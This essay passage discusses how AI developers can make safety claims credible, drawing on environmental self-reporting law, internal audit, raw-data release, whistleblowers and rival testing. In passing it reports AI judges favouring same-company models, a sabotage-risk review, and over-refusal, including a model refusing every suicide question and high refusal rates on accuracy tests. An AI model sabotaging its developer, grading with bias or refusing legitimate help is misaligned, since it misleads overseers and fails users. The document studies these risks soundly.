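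Fear of inspectors seems to drive many disclosures. An early draft of Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (2007) summarises research showing that companies are most likely to report their own violations when they expect to be caught, for example after a recent inspection. If an agency inspected much less because companies were reporting on themselves, the companies might therefore stop reporting.

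This limits how far the findings apply to AI. A clean record at a chemical plant meant that regulators had inspected it regularly and cited it for nothing. Most AI developers have never had routine inspections of their safety work, so their lack of past violations is very weak evidence.

### Does exposure discourage honest self-criticism?

The EPA offered companies leniency, but many wanted to keep their internal reviews secret. They argued that if frank reviews could be used in court, staff would stop writing them and problems would go unfixed. Some US courts accepted this argument and recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis, which lets a company withhold such reviews even if no lawyer was involved.

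In an early case, *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a patient had died and the family's side wanted the minutes of meetings at which doctors had discussed his care. A federal judge in Washington refused, reasoning that doctors wouldn't criticise one another's work openly if their words could be used in a malpractice suit. Companies later claimed the same protection in cases about job discrimination, railway safety and defective products.

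Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?*, an article by a law firm, lists the usual conditions:

- The document results from the company's critical analysis of itself.
- The public has a strong interest in keeping that kind of information flowing.
- Companies would produce less of it if they had to hand it over.
- The company expected to keep the document confidential, and has done so.

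The article cites *Tice v. American Airlines* as a case in which a company met them. Environmental Law Reporter (1995) summarises a ruling in which a federal court applied a similar list to the owner of a polluted site and added that the analysis must look back at past conduct. Under that version, the triage company might protect its weekly reviews of missed patients but not its plans for the next release. Even where a court accepts the protection, it is qualified, not absolute, as Gish explains in *The self-critical analysis privilege and environmental audit reports*.

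Other courts refused to recognise the privilege. In *Spencer Savings Bank v. Excell Mortgage Corp* (1997), the federal court in New Jersey held that it did not exist in federal common law, so a bank that was suing a mortgage company had to hand over reports from its own loan review committee. A year later, the judge in *Morgan v. Union Pacific Railroad* complained of a "vast array of inconsistent decisions". Most federal appeals courts have declined to recognise or apply the privilege.

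Judges who refused to keep internal reviews confidential had two good replies to the argument that disclosure makes reviewers less candid. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit ordered disclosure because companies have plenty of reasons to review safety even without confidentiality, above all to avoid being sued. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), about confidential reviews of professors, the Supreme Court accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but thought others would support their criticisms with specific examples. If so, disclosure could make the reviews better evidence.

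Keeping a company's self-assessments confidential can also hurt people with claims against it. *The Self-Critical Analysis Privilege and Discovery of Affirmative Action Plans* argues that employees suing for discrimination should be able to see their employers' plans for avoiding it. Similarly, a patient's family has no other way to learn what the triage company knew about its missed cases.

Fear of exposure changes behaviour, as lawyers' advice to data-breach investigators shows. The EPA's approach seems better than keeping reviews secret, because it reduces the penalty for a problem the company reports while keeping the problem visible. Secrecy might produce franker reviews, but nobody outside the company could use them as evidence. A company also can't normally quote the favourable parts of a privileged document in court and withhold the rest.

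### Internal audit

A well-protected internal auditor can make a company's own work more credible. Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier AI developer could set up an audit function that reports directly to the board. An ordinary safety team, by contrast, reports to managers who may want to launch on time.

An audit can examine the model itself, including whether tests of dangerous capabilities are sound. It can also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, and governance, meaning who can approve or stop a release. An audit of only one of these can mislead. For example, before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but hadn't patched a known flaw.

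The company also has to decide who does the work.

- An in-house team knows the company best and can follow up for years, but outsiders may think it is "marking one's own homework".
- Under co-sourcing, an internal head of audit runs the function and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs.
- An outsourced function looks most independent and is quick to set up. But the firm may sell the company other services, and it knows less about how the controls really work.

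Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can call on outsiders. Their example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions, not on the underlying evidence, so co-sourcing of this kind may do more for a report's credibility than for how well it is checked. Gomez and colleagues' ratings of the three options are reasoned judgements, since hardly any AI developer has tried all three.

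An auditor's access matters more than the choice of staff. An auditor who gets only policies and organisation charts can confirm that the rules exist, but she needs incident records, staff interviews, logs and code to find out whether anyone follows them. The paper suggests managing the security risk with tiers of access, secure rooms and time limits instead of denying her access.

An annual audit could also be three releases out of date, because major models come out roughly every 110 days. Gomez and colleagues think annual audits suit governance, which changes slowly, and suggest auditing models more often after an incident or a surprising jump in ability. A quick review of a new problem could take six to eight weeks.

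### Raw data, published failures and whistleblowers

A company can also let others redo its work. If the triage company hands over all 1,000 cases with the doctors' labels, the rankings and the cutoff, a hospital can recount the misses and see how the number changes when it moves the cutoff. The company still chose the cases, but the hospital no longer has to trust the company's arithmetic or its definition of a miss.

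Raw data are especially useful when software does the marking. Developers increasingly use AI models to judge other models' answers, and Kumari reports that Anthropic has warned that these judges may favour models from the same company. A judge may also pass a harmful answer because the answer includes a warning. A developer that uses its own model as the judge could therefore get a flattering score without intending to. If the developer publishes the full conversations, an outsider can mark them again with a different judge.

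Anthropic warned in a research paper of 13 November 2026 that current safety tests have flaws. For example, a model that refuses every question about suicide can score well while failing the people who need help. Publishing this is useful, but it harms Anthropic less than disclosing a specific failure would, because the flaws affect its rivals' tests too.

Whistleblowers make it harder to hide a bad result. Suppose ten employees know that the triage software failed a test, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40%. A hospital that was 70% confident in the company's assurance should then be about 80% confident after a year without a complaint, assuming staff would have nothing to report if the assurance were true. Silence is much weaker evidence where staff fear losing their jobs or shares. Until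 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their vested shares.

### Tests by a rival

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and each published its findings that August. Both relaxed some safeguards around their models so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

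Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them but made more errors.

A rival's praise is strong evidence, because the rival would rather not give it. Its criticism needs more checking, and a company that designs tests around its own models may find faults in another's because it tests for different things. Each company also knew the other was about to publish a report on it, which may have made both more polite. Competitors cannot replace a neutral assessor on questions where they share an interest, such as whether the whole industry is moving too fast.

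### What the large developers had done by late 2026

| Condition | How far large developers met it |
|---|---|
| Internal audit of safety, reporting to the board | Little public sign of it |
| Raw data that others can rerun | Partly, for chosen outsiders |
| Published failures | Partly |
| Protected whistleblowers | Partly, mostly because of the law |
| Tests by a rival | OpenAI and Anthropic, on released models |

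In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at these companies went beyond particular model tests and security certificates to cover company-wide controls. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to make someone responsible for assurance about their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them choose how. Anthropic's stock market listing brings duties to assess its controls over financial reporting, but not its safety tests.

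OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study its agents' transcripts, but the public can't rerun the analysis. OpenAI also published serious mistakes of its own, though it told the public about far fewer incidents than it reported to California's investigators. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns, but staff outside that group may also see problems.
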